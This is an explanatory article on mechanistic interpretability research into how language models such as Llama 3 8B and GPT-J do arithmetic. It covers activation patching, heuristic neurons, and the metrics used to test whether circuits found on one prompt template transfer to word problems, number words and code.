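# Whether arithmetic mechanisms found on one prompt template transfer to other tasks and formats in language models

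## How an arithmetic mechanism is found from one prompt template

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour, and what those parts compute. Arithmetic in language models has become a standard test case because answers are easy to check, researchers can generate thousands of problems, and a network might solve them in quite different ways, from memorising sums to running something like column addition. Studies usually begin with a template, a fixed prompt wording in which only the numbers change. With the template "A+B=", a researcher gives the model a few hundred prompts like "42+20=" and looks for the parts that produce the answers.

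People also give language models sums written in number words, story problems, code, or Italian. A search that uses only "A+B=" prompts can't show whether the parts of the model it finds also compute those sums.

### Inside the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, splits "44+22=" into four tokens: 44, +, 22 and =. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which both read the vector at a position and add something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any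 depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far.

Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head can read from the residual stream at the token 44 and write to the stream at the token =. An MLP works on one position at a time. It has thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the incoming stream. Each neuron also has a fixed output vector. The MLP multiplies each output vector by its neuron's activation and adds the sum to the stream.

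After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. In "44+22=" the final token is the equals sign, which by itself contains no information about 44 or 22. To answer 66, the model has to use attention to bring the operands (here, 44 and 22), or something computed from them, to that position. Much of the research on arithmetic therefore focuses on that position.

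### Ablation and patching

The bluntest way to test whether a component matters is ablation, which replaces its activity with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, to see whether the model still outputs 66. But a component can matter for many reasons, since the prompt contains numbers, ends in an equals sign, and requires a sum. Ablation does not distinguish between a component that handles addition and one that registers that a number should come next.

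Activation patching narrows this down with a second prompt. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, pair "44+22=" with "44-22=". The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the plus prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the minus prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved value.
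3. Measure how far the model's preference has moved from 22 towards 66.

For the measurement, write $x$ for the plus prompt, $x'$ for the minus prompt and $z$ for whatever run is under test. Assuming the model answers both prompts correctly, its preference is $m(z) = \log P(66 \mid z) - \log P(22 \mid z)$, which de Varda and colleagues rescale:

$$M(z) = \frac{m(z) - m(x')}{m(x) - m(x')}$$

$M$ is 0 on the unpatched minus prompt and 1 on the plus prompt, so a patch that yields $M = 0.3$ has moved the model 30% of the way from the minus result to the plus result.

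One can also patch in the other direction, from the minus run into the plus run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions test different things. Patching clean activations into the altered run tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while patching altered activations into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs that component. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, breaking only one of them leaves the behaviour unchanged.

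Patching also detects only parts of the model whose activations differ between the two prompts. Both prompts here contain 44 and 22, so a head that copies 44 to the final token has the same activation in both runs, and swapping it has no effect. This pair can therefore find parts that depend on the operator, but finding the parts that carry operands requires changing the operands. Heimersheim and Nanda caution more generally that patching results hold for the distribution of prompts used to produce them and are not evidence about behaviour outside it.

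Patching needs one run of the model per component, which is too slow for every neuron in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. For a neuron $i$ with activation $a_i$,

$$\text{attrib}_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\nabla_i M$$

where $\nabla_i M$ is the slope of $M$ with respect to that activation on the minus prompt. Suppose a neuron has activation 0.9 on the plus prompt and 0.1 on the minus prompt, and the slope is 0.25. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, a fifth of the way from 22 to 66. The whole model takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The price is a straight-line approximation, which underrates a component wherever the curve happens to be flat at the starting point. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a common remedy, averaging the gradient along a path between the two prompts.

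### From the operands to the late MLPs

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used patching to follow numbers through GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. For each of the four basic operators they took six wordings from a 2022 paper by Ehud Karpas and colleagues, ranging from "How much is 11 plus 7?" to the bare "11 + 7 =", and put two solved examples in front of every question. The prompts in a pair differed only in their operands. The authors copied the output of one attention block or one MLP, at one position, from the donor prompt into the target prompt, and computed what they call the indirect effect:

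$$\text{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r')}{P^*(r')}\right) - 1$$

Here $r$ is the donor's result, $r'$ is the target's, and $P$ and $P^*$ are the model's probabilities before and after the patch. A large value means the patch shifted the prediction towards the donor's answer.

Large effects appeared in the first-layer MLPs at the operand tokens, and at the final token in the attention blocks of layers 11–18 and the MLPs around layer 20. This suggests that early layers encode the numbers, attention carries them to the end of the prompt, and late MLPs compute the result. The effects don't prove this, because a late MLP that only passed the operands along would also show a large effect.

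Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of sums that share a result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a component that carries the result should do almost nothing here, because the result is 32 either way, while swapping one that carries operands should still disturb the model. MLPs in the upper half of the network at the final token had accounted for 40.2% of the total (log-scaled) effect of all MLPs in the first experiment, but their share fell to 4.4% when the result was held fixed. The effect of attention hardly changed. Three other models, Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA trained further on arithmetic, showed similar drops. This control makes the study persuasive because it distinguishes components that carry the result from those that carry operands, which the first experiment could not do.

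Later work supports the location of the effect more than its size. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) repeats the GPT-J experiment and finds the same shape, but attributes much of the peak's height to the formula, which divides by the probability of the donor's answer before patching, usually a tiny number. (Stolfo and colleagues had checked their sites with log probabilities and found the same ones.) In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) converted the residual stream at the final token into a predicted word after every component, as if the model stopped there. In GPT-NeoX-20B, operands appeared as the top prediction after attention blocks but never after MLPs, and for larger sums the correct answer appeared only from about layer 35 of 44. GPT-2 XL, which is bad at arithmetic, did not show this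 difference between attention blocks and MLPs, so the route may be specific to models that can add.

Stolfo and colleagues also ran what amount to the first transfer tests. When they replaced digits with number words, the late MLPs' share was 27.8%, and it fell to 4.5% with the result fixed, so the same region seems to do the same kind of job. It is unclear how much the gap between 27.8% and the 40.2% for digits matters, because the number words ran only from one to twenty (longer ones split into several tokens), while the digits ran up to 300. For contrast, they tested two tasks that need no calculation. The share was 8.7% when the answer was a number already in the prompt, such as how many of one item Paul has when the prompt lists his quantities of two, and 4.2% for factual questions about capitals and birthplaces.

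They then measured the effects of single neurons, defined as the 4,096 dimensions of the MLP output at layer 19. For each task, they listed the 400 neurons with the largest effects, this time using only numbers up to twenty.

| Lists compared | Share of the 400 in common |
|---|---|
| Sums in digits and sums in words | 50% |
| Sums and number retrieval | 22–23% |
| Sums and factual questions | 9–10% |
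| Two random lists | 9.8% |

The 50% overlap is far above chance, but half the neurons on each list still differ after about the mildest possible change of format, writing "two" instead of "2". Later studies mostly report overlap as a Jaccard index, the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons across both lists, and on that scale 50% becomes one third. The lists also ignore the size of each neuron's effect, as the authors point out, so the shared neurons could account for most of the total effect or little of it.

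### The bag of heuristics

The 2023 study located the MLPs that supply the result but did not explain how they compute it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, mainly in Llama 3 8B and with prompts such as "226-68=". They first used patching to find a circuit, a small set of components said to produce the behaviour. For addition, the circuit needed only six attention heads along with the MLPs. Three heads were used for all four operators, and each copied one token (the first operand, the operator or the second operand) to the final position.

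To check the circuit they measured its faithfulness, how much of the model's behaviour survives when only the circuit is left intact. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity over arithmetic prompts and computed

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

where $NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the largest logit, $c$ is the circuit, $M$ here is the full model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component averaged out. The circuit scored 0.96 on average across the operators. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept only 200 neurons, about 1.5%, in each of the middle and late MLPs. The operators draw on partly different neurons: the sets for any two of them overlap by 54% on average, as a Jaccard index.

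To find out what these neurons respond to, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of operands and found bands, stripes and grids. They used these plots to draw up a short list of neuron types. They also looked at which number tokens each neuron's output vector promotes.

| Type | Active when | An example from Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | differences between 150 and 180 |
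| Modulo | an operand or the result leaves a given remainder | differences divisible by 8; favours 192, 384, 288 |
| Pattern | an operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | sums with a 6 in the tens place; favours 164, 163, 464 |
| Identical operands | the two operands are equal | subtraction; favours 0 |

Some neurons respond to the result and directly promote matching answers. Others respond to only one operand, and later layers often use what they write to the residual stream. Division also has a type of neuron that promotes a handful of unrelated results.

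No single neuron of this sort can add. The claim is that enough of them together can favour one answer over all others. Take "44+22=" and imagine three neurons that are active on it. A range neuron adds 2 to the logits of all numbers from 60 to 80. A pattern neuron adds 1.5 to numbers ending in 6. A modulo neuron adds 1 to multiples of 3. (An identical-operands neuron stays silent, since 44 and 22 differ.)

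| Candidate answer | Range 60–80 | Ends in 6 | Multiple of 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 76 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 63 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 96 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 61 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The logit for the answer, 66, is one higher than the logit for 76, which makes 66 about 2.7 times as probable. Without the modulo neuron, the two logits are equal. A real model uses hundreds of such neurons for any one sum, so removing a few usually shrinks the margin without changing the answer.

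An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic type. It counted a neuron as matching a type if at least 60% of the prompts the type predicts were among those to which the neuron contributed most. But the researchers chose the types by eye and the threshold by hand, as they acknowledge. The causal tests are stronger evidence. Zeroing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the type by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. The researchers also removed, for each prompt, neurons whose types matched the operands and result. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of heuristic neurons that did not match, which would be hard to explain if the types did not reflect what the neurons do.

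Prompts the model answered wrongly had more matching neurons on average than prompts it answered correctly, so the errors don't seem to come from too few heuristics applying. However, the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on the wrongly answered prompts.

How the MLPs add is less settled than where they do it. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) describe much the same neurons differently, sorting them by the digit position they track. When they copied the activations of the units-digit neurons from 261 + 512 (773) into a run on 347 + 231 (578), the model answered 573, with only the last digit changed. Over all such swaps in Llama 3 8B, the prediction changed to exactly the expected hybrid in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. These groups include a large part of each MLP, whereas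 Nikankin and colleagues kept 1.5%. A pattern neuron for "ends in 6" would fit either account. Another line of work describes the numbers themselves as positions on circles, or Fourier features.

### How narrow the discovery data are

Nikankin and colleagues found their circuit with 100 prompts per operator, all of which the model had answered correctly. Each prompt had four tokens in a fixed order, including two operands, and every number fit into a single token.

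Researchers keep only the prompts a model answers correctly so that the circuit doesn't include whatever the model does when it guesses. De Varda and colleagues found some support for this practice. They built one circuit from numeric sums that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly and another from sums it had got wrong, then tested how well use of each circuit predicted success on sums in words. The correlations were 0.30 to 0.38 for the first circuit and −0.05 to 0.11 for the second, though the second was based on a quarter as many prompts. The filter also means that the circuit describes only the cases the model gets right. Nikankin and colleagues analysed both Llama 3 8B, which gets 97% of their additions right and so loses few prompts, and GPT-J, which gets only 23% of additions and 9% of subtractions right. GPT-J reached 69% on addition in Stolfo and colleagues' study, where the prompts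 included two solved examples and most questions were in words. The number ranges also differed, so the format may not explain the whole gap, but the two sets of prompts don't seem interchangeable.

With two operands, researchers can plot a neuron's whole behaviour in two dimensions, one per operand, and most of the classification depends on that plot. Three operands would also have been hard to study because the older models can barely handle them. Pythia 2.8B answered 0.9% of three-operand questions correctly. After Stolfo and colleagues trained it further, it answered about 40% correctly, and the late MLP site, absent before, appeared. This is encouraging for the general route, but it doesn't show how a model holds an intermediate result or whether the same heuristic neurons serve both steps.

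When each number is a single token, the model gives its whole answer in one prediction, so the probability of an answer such as 158 can be read off directly. The limit for single-token numbers is 1,000 in Llama 3 and 520 in GPT-J and Pythia. Many models do not represent numbers this way. Of the four models in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, Llama and GPT-2 give a numeric answer as one token, while Qwen and Gemma write it digit by digit. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that the early Llama models also split numbers into digits, which is why Stolfo and colleagues had to restrict LLaMA 7B to single-digit results. A model that writes 158 as 1, 5, 8 has to write the hundreds digit before the lower digits that could produce a carry. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the same analysis might give different results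 for such models. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues did find digit-position groups in Gemma 2 9B as well as in models with multi-digit tokens, but their main experiments left out every sum with a carry.

The single symbolic template matters most for transfer. Its four tokens have fixed positions, with the first operand always at position one and the answer always after position four, so researchers can average activations at each position and compare prompts directly. Nikankin and colleagues dropped the solved examples that Stolfo and colleagues had used, to keep out components with no direct link to arithmetic. But they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages that also came from arithmetic prompts. If a component does the same thing on every prompt of the form "A+B=", such as signalling that a number should come next, its average is nearly identical to its normal activity. Replacing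 it with that average changes almost nothing, so it never enters the circuit, however much the model depends on it. The model may do that part of the work quite differently in a word problem, and the prompts used in the search never activated the components that interpret "altogether" as addition.

The faithfulness of 0.96 was measured only on "A+B=" and three related templates. Later studies test whether the late-MLP route and the heuristic neurons also appear in other settings. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) looks for the same neurons in word problems and code, while other studies reduce the model to one arithmetic subgraph and then change the prompt's wording.

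## What it means for a mechanism to transfer, and how transfer is measured

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit using prompts like "42+20=" and reports that it transfers to word problems. This could mean that the same neurons matter for both, that the same connections are enough to produce both answers, or that the model follows the same steps for both, perhaps using different components. One of these claims can be true while another is false, so each needs its own experiment.

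### Five things that could carry over

The weakest claim of transfer is that the heads, MLPs or neurons that matter for sums in digits also matter for sums in words. Two circuits can share these components but connect them differently. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports an extreme case in GPT-2 small. Other researchers had already mapped by hand a circuit for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A fast automatic search produced a circuit with at least 90% of the hand-mapped components, but the model lost all of its preference for "Mary" when Hanna and colleagues left only that circuit's connections intact. This shows that a matching list of components is weak evidence of a matching circuit, though it is not a case of failed transfer, because both circuits are for the same task.

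Claiming that two tasks share a pattern of connections is stronger, but it doesn't specify which activations pass along them. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) transfer only a circuit's list of connections from one task to another, and take all the activations from the new task's prompts. Activations can differ even where the parts are shared. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* reports that a model solves most of the problems it had gotten wrong in one format when the researchers replace the shared neurons' activations with those from a format where it succeeded.

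An activation vector mixes many kinds of information. To move only one of them, researchers usually look for a direction, or a subspace (a few directions together), that encodes a single quantity. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, uses the integers 0 to 15 and the letters a to p. Shan gives the model the number 3 twice, asking first for the next item and then for the previous one, and subtracts the first activation from the second. The difference should represent the change from "next" to "previous". Shan then adds it to the activation on a prompt that asks for the letter after i, and checks whether the model shifts from j towards h. Copying the whole activation from the number prompt would probably have carried over the 3 as well, and favoured the answer 2. The shift did occur for this combination, the only one of 36 to pass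 both of Shan's rounds of testing.

A direction can transfer to a new task even if the algorithm that uses it does not. The same subspace might encode 44 in "44+22=" and in "44×22=", but the model has to do different things with it. An algorithm can also transfer when different components implement it. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) cites work on models that take both images and text, in which the circuits for the two kinds of input are largely disjoint but perform similar functions. A model could likewise add digits and Italian number words with two separate groups of neurons that both track ranges and last digits, so checking for shared neurons would not reveal the shared algorithm.

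### How far away the target is

Results also depend on what the circuit is supposed to transfer to. In rough order of distance from "42+20=", the targets are:

| Target | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | "57+31=" | the operands |
| Reworded template | "What is the sum of 42 and 20?" | the words around the operands |
| New format | a story about 42 apples and 20 more; Python code; "forty-two plus twenty" | how the model has to find the operands and the operation |
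| Related task | the month four months after June | what the model adds, or what it does with the result |
| Meaningless input | "42 of + the 20 =" | there is no right answer |

The order is only rough because prompts can differ in several ways at once. "10 + 30 + 20 =" looks much more like "10 + 50 =" than a word problem does, but it requires an extra step. Rai and colleagues therefore change one thing at a time. They compare prompts with two and three operands, and separately compare different phrasings, keeping the answer the same (60 in this case) where they can.

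Kisako and colleagues vary the symbols in a prompt separately from the calculation it requires. "Two times twelve plus three" requires the same calculation as "2 * 12 + 3" but shares no symbols with it. Asking the model to write out "2 * 12 + 3" in words keeps the symbols but requires no calculation. The circuit for arithmetic in digits should resemble the circuit for writing out if circuits depend on the surface of the prompt, or the circuit for arithmetic in number words if they depend on the calculation.

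Most scores depend on a right answer, which meaningless prompts don't have. For these prompts, the researcher has to decide beforehand what the mechanism would produce if it ran anyway, such as 62, and look for that result.

### Overlap

The simplest measure is the Jaccard index again, now for two circuits found separately, with $A$ and $B$ as their sets of components or connections:

$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

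To take an invented example, let a model have 10,000 units, and let the circuit for digits and the circuit for words contain 100 units each, 25 of them shared. Together they contain 175 distinct units, so the overlap is 25/175 = 0.143. That looks low, but two random sets of 100 would share one unit on average, for an overlap of about 1/199, or 0.005. Hanna and colleagues test for chance with the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of sharing exactly $k$ units when one circuit has $n$ units, the other has $K$, and the model has $N$:

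$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Summing this from $k = 25$ upwards gives a probability so small that chance can be ruled out.

The overlap expected by chance depends heavily on circuit size. If each circuit contains a fraction $p$ of all units, random circuits overlap by about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.005 when $p$ is 1%, 0.026 when it is 5%, and 0.33 when it is 50%. Measured overlap also depends on which units are counted. When Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuits for different tasks, the overlap was at least 0.25 for every pair when they counted components, but often only 0.05 to 0.15 when they counted connections.

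Overlap doesn't account for how much each unit matters. It is also the same in both directions, whereas transfer can differ by direction. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming categories ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") with one for naming the country a capital belongs to. The two circuits' components overlapped by 0.58. The category circuit recovered 61% of the model's performance on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit recovered 20% on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which may explain the difference.

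### Faithfulness

To find out whether a borrowed circuit works, a researcher has to run the model with it. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, restrict the model to a subgraph and count how many of its correct answers remain:

$$F_{\text{acc}} = P(\text{circuit correct} \mid \text{model correct})$$

If the full model gets 800 of 1,000 prompts right and the circuit gets 600 of those 800 right, the score is 0.75, whatever the circuit does on the other 200. Counting only the prompts the model gets right keeps a hard task from looking like a failed transfer, but it can leave a small and unusual sample. Llama 3 8B answers 99.4% of prompts of the form A+B+C correctly but only 29.6% of those of the form A−B+C, so for A−B+C the score covers fewer than a third of the prompts, probably the easier ones. The score also depends only on the circuit's top answer, so a circuit that gives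 the correct answer, 62, only slightly more probability than 63 would still count as fully faithful.

The other common measure uses the strength of the model's preference and rescales it, much as Nikankin and colleagues' score does. Let $m$ be the score given to the right answer, usually its logit minus the logit of the answer to a corrupted prompt (one with different numbers, say). The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, but gives every connection outside the circuit the activation it has on the corrupted prompt. Then

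$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}$$

where "clean" and "corrupted" stand for the full model's runs on the two prompts. All of these runs use the target format.

In an example with invented numbers, $m$ on word problems is 4.0 for the clean prompt and −2.0 for the corrupted one. It is 2.5 with a circuit found on "A+B=" and 3.4 with one found on word problems.

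$$F_{\text{borrowed}} = \frac{2.5 + 2.0}{4.0 + 2.0} = 0.75 \qquad F_{\text{own}} = \frac{3.4 + 2.0}{4.0 + 2.0} = 0.90$$

The transferred circuit recovers 0.75/0.90 = 0.83 of what the target's own circuit recovers. The target's own circuit also misses 10 of the 25 percentage points that the transferred circuit misses.

Whether this counts as successful transfer depends on how the scores are compared. Kisako and colleagues plot the ratio, here 0.83, which looks high. Rai and colleagues use the difference, here 0.15, and compare it with a noise floor. To set this floor, they resample the test prompts twice, record how far the same circuit's two scores differ, and repeat this 2,000 times. The floor is the 95th percentile of these differences. It was between 0.013 and 0.031 for their arithmetic prompts, so a shortfall of 0.15 would count as a failure. It reached 0.219 on their noisiest task, where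 the same shortfall would pass.

### Scores above 1 and below 0

Accuracy-based faithfulness is a proportion, so it stays between 0 and 1, but normalised faithfulness can fall outside that range. It exceeds 1 when a circuit does better than the full model, which can happen if the circuit leaves out components that push against the right answer. In the example above, $m(\text{circuit}) = 5.0$ would give $F = 1.17$. $F$ is negative when the circuit favours the wrong answer more strongly than the corrupted run does, so $m(\text{circuit}) = -2.6$ would give $F = -0.10$.

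Whether a faithfulness score of 1.17 is better than 1 depends on the aim. *MIB* separates two uses of faithfulness that researchers often mix: finding the parts of a model that help performance, and finding the parts that reproduce the model's behavior. Its first measure rises when a circuit outperforms the model, while its second treats any distance from 1 as an error. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) uses both and suggests the distance measure when the aim is to explain the full algorithm. Work on transfer usually has that aim, so a score well above 1 should raise doubts about the circuit.

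Extreme scores can also come from a small denominator. If the clean run scores 0.3 and the corrupted run scores 0.1, a circuit that scores 0.6 gets an $F$ of 2.5. Rai and colleagues found a case outside arithmetic where a borrowed circuit scored 2.49 and the target's own circuit scored 0.57. The noise floor was about 1.22, and they dropped the comparison.

Dividing by the score of the task's own circuit can cause the same trouble. In Gemma 2 2B, Kisako and colleagues' circuit for picking out the first term to calculate in expressions like "6 + 2 * 5" scored only 0.24 on that task. Their circuit for naming categories, which has nothing to do with arithmetic, scored 0.26 on the same task. The ratio is 1.08, which on its own would look like perfect transfer.

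### Why figures from different papers do not compare

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices involved in any test of a circuit's faithfulness, including whether to ablate components or connections, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. No two of the seven earlier studies they examined made all the same choices. The original study of the Mary-and-John circuit reported a faithfulness of 87%, but the same circuit scored above 100% or below 0% with other reasonable choices.

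The measured recovery depends on whether the scores are averaged across prompts before or after dividing. In an invented example with two prompts, the clean and corrupted scores differ by 6.0 on the first, and the circuit recovers 4.5. On the second, they differ by 0.2, and the circuit recovers 0.6. Averaging first and then dividing gives 5.1/6.2 = 0.82, while dividing first and then averaging gives (0.75 + 3.0)/2 = 1.88.

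The arithmetic studies differ in the same ways:

| Study | What it scores | What it does outside the circuit | What a score of 0 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | right answer's logit, divided by the largest logit | uses averages over arithmetic prompts | the model with everything averaged |
| *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* | the same | averages MLP neurons, from layer 16 onwards only | the model with everything averaged |
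| Mamidanna and colleagues | share of correct answers kept | averages the context in early layers, cuts attention links later | no correct answers kept |
| Kisako and colleagues | right answer's logit minus the corrupted answer's | uses activations from a corrupted prompt | the full model on the corrupted prompt |

The first two rows use the same formula and the same zero, but their scores mean different things. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* leaves all attention heads and the first 16 layers untouched during the test, but its zero comes from a model in which everything is averaged. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score well above 0.

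Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages leaves in place the signal that a number should come next, as it does for Nikankin and colleagues' circuit. Replacing them with zeros removes that signal, so the circuit has to include the components that supply it. A circuit that needs the signal from outside might pass on "A+B=" and fail on a word problem, or pass on both if the averages for the word problem come from word problems. Comparisons are safest within one study, where the same procedure produces every result.

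### Interchange accuracy

Faithfulness shows that a set of parts is enough to produce the answer, but not how they produce it. To test a proposed algorithm, researchers pick one of its intermediate values, hypothesize where the model stores it, and swap that value between two prompts.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the model solves "3+4+5=" by first adding 3 and 4 and storing the subtotal in a certain subspace. The donor prompt is "10+20+1=", with a subtotal of 30. If the researcher copies the contents of that subspace from the donor into the target, the algorithm predicts 30 + 5 = 35. An answer of 35 counts as a match. If the model still answers 12, either the subtotal is somewhere else or the model never computes one. Over $N$ pairs of target $t_i$ and donor $d_i$,

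$$\text{interchange accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{model}(t_i \leftarrow d_i) = \text{algorithm}(t_i \leftarrow d_i)\big]$$

where the arrow stands for the swap and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The stored value need not line up with single neurons. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) rotates the activation vector and assigns each variable of the algorithm to a subspace of the result. To test transfer, a researcher can find the subspace with prompts in digits and then make the swaps in word problems.

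Correct answers alone don't show which algorithm a network uses. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network with two true-or-false inputs that gives the right answer for all four input combinations. The algorithm proposed for it has two intermediate variables, and testing each one on all 16 ordered pairs of combinations takes 32 swaps. Six of these give the wrong result, so the interchange accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) explains that a single mismatch refutes the claim that the network implements the algorithm exactly. Interchange accuracy therefore measures how nearly the claim holds.

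The score is always between 0 and 1, but the choice of pairs can inflate it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that if donor and target are the same prompt, interchange accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy. The same problem arises when the two prompts have equal intermediate values, because the swap changes nothing and any model that can add will match the algorithm's prediction. A wrong algorithm will also match by chance half the time if there are two equally likely answers, but almost never if there are hundreds.

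### Controls

A sound test of transfer needs most of the following:

- Random sets of the same size. If 200 random neurons from the same layers transfer as well as the circuit, the circuit is not special. Shan compares each difference vector with 32 random vectors of the same length, and also with the difference for a wrong operation.
- The target format's own circuit, as a ceiling. Its raw score belongs next to any ratio, for the reason the Gemma example shows.
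- The full model's accuracy on the target. In Kisako and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B answered 96% of sums in digits correctly but 11.4% of word problems. A low score on those word problems could simply mean that there was little successful computation to find. Shan required at least 14 correct answers out of 16 for each operation and set of symbols before measuring anything, and only six of the 36 combinations qualified in the second round.
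- Mismatched donors. If activations from "42+20=" repair a failed word problem about 42 and 20, they may have restarted the computation or just delivered a finished 62. A donor such as "57+31=" helps to tell these apart. If the model now says 88, the patch carried the donor's result or its operands. If it says 62, the patch supplied something more general, such as the operation.
- Held-out prompts. A search over thousands of neurons will pick some that helped by luck on the prompts it used. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* finds neurons with 100 prompts per operator and format and tests them on another 100.
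- Several circuit sizes. A circuit with every connection in the model transfers perfectly to everything. *MIB* uses ten sizes, from 0.1% of connections to all of them. Kisako and colleagues use the top 2.5%, the top 5%, and the smallest circuit that exceeds 0.85 on its own task. They suspect that their fixed-size circuits for writing out expressions did fairly well on sums because they included connections that writing out did not need.

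A circuit can pass all of these controls even if it is two mechanisms joined together. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an even mixture of sums and a memory task, in which the model has to recall which object is in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes. But a circuit found on sums alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on sums. Nearly all of the joint circuit's connections also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits. A circuit found on a mixture of digits and word problems could also work in both formats by combining two mechanisms, so researchers need to search on each format separately before they can say that the two share a mechanism.

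## Restricting a model to one arithmetic subgraph and changing the template

Mamidanna and colleagues tested transfer in Llama 3 8B by holding a mechanism fixed and changing only the prompt. They identified the minimum computation the model needs for prompts of the form "A + B + C = ", removed the rest, and gave the reduced model sums in other wordings. It still correctly answered nearly all the plainly worded ones, such as "The sum of 42 and 20 is", but almost no word problems or Python programs, although the full model answers more than 99% of those correctly.

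### Averaging out the other operands

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, which Mamidanna and colleagues number from 0 to 31. They wanted to know how many layers the model could run before information about the specific numbers in the prompt had to move between tokens.

Blocking attention in the early layers would be too destructive a test, because it also removes what all prompts of this form have in common, such as the fact that they add three numbers. Averaging each position over many prompts, as Nikankin and colleagues did outside their circuit, would delete the number 42 even from its own position. Context-aware mean ablation (CAMA) averages only over prompts that have the same token at the position in question:

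$$\text{CAMA}_t(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_t^{w}(p_j)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt under test, $w$ is the number of waiting layers, and $h_t^{w}(p_j)$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after those layers when the model reads the prompt $p_j$. The $n$ prompts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ come from the same template as $p$, with the same token as $p$ at position $t$ and random operands elsewhere.

In "42 + 20 + 15 = ", the replacement for the state at 20 is an average over prompts that begin "7 + 20", "88 + 20" and so on. Whatever comes after 20 makes no difference, because tokens attend only backwards. Suppose, as a simplification, that the state at 20 is a sum of three parts: $u(20)$ from the token itself, $c$ from the template, and $r(42)$ from whatever has arrived from the first operand. CAMA then makes the change

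$$u(20) + c + r(42) \;\longrightarrow\; u(20) + c + \bar{r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the same for every first operand. The position still encodes 20 and its place in a three-number sum, but nothing about 42. At the equals sign, the average removes all three operands.

### Limiting attention after the wait

In the later layers, attention-based peeking limits the positions each token can attend to. Each position $t$ has a set $K_t$ of allowed positions, and its attention scores for all other positions are set to $-\infty$, which makes the corresponding weights zero. In this study, a token can attend either to itself and all earlier tokens, as normal, or only to itself. Every set also includes the marker that opens the text. Tokens in Llama attend strongly to this marker whatever the prompt, and performance collapsed when that attention was blocked.

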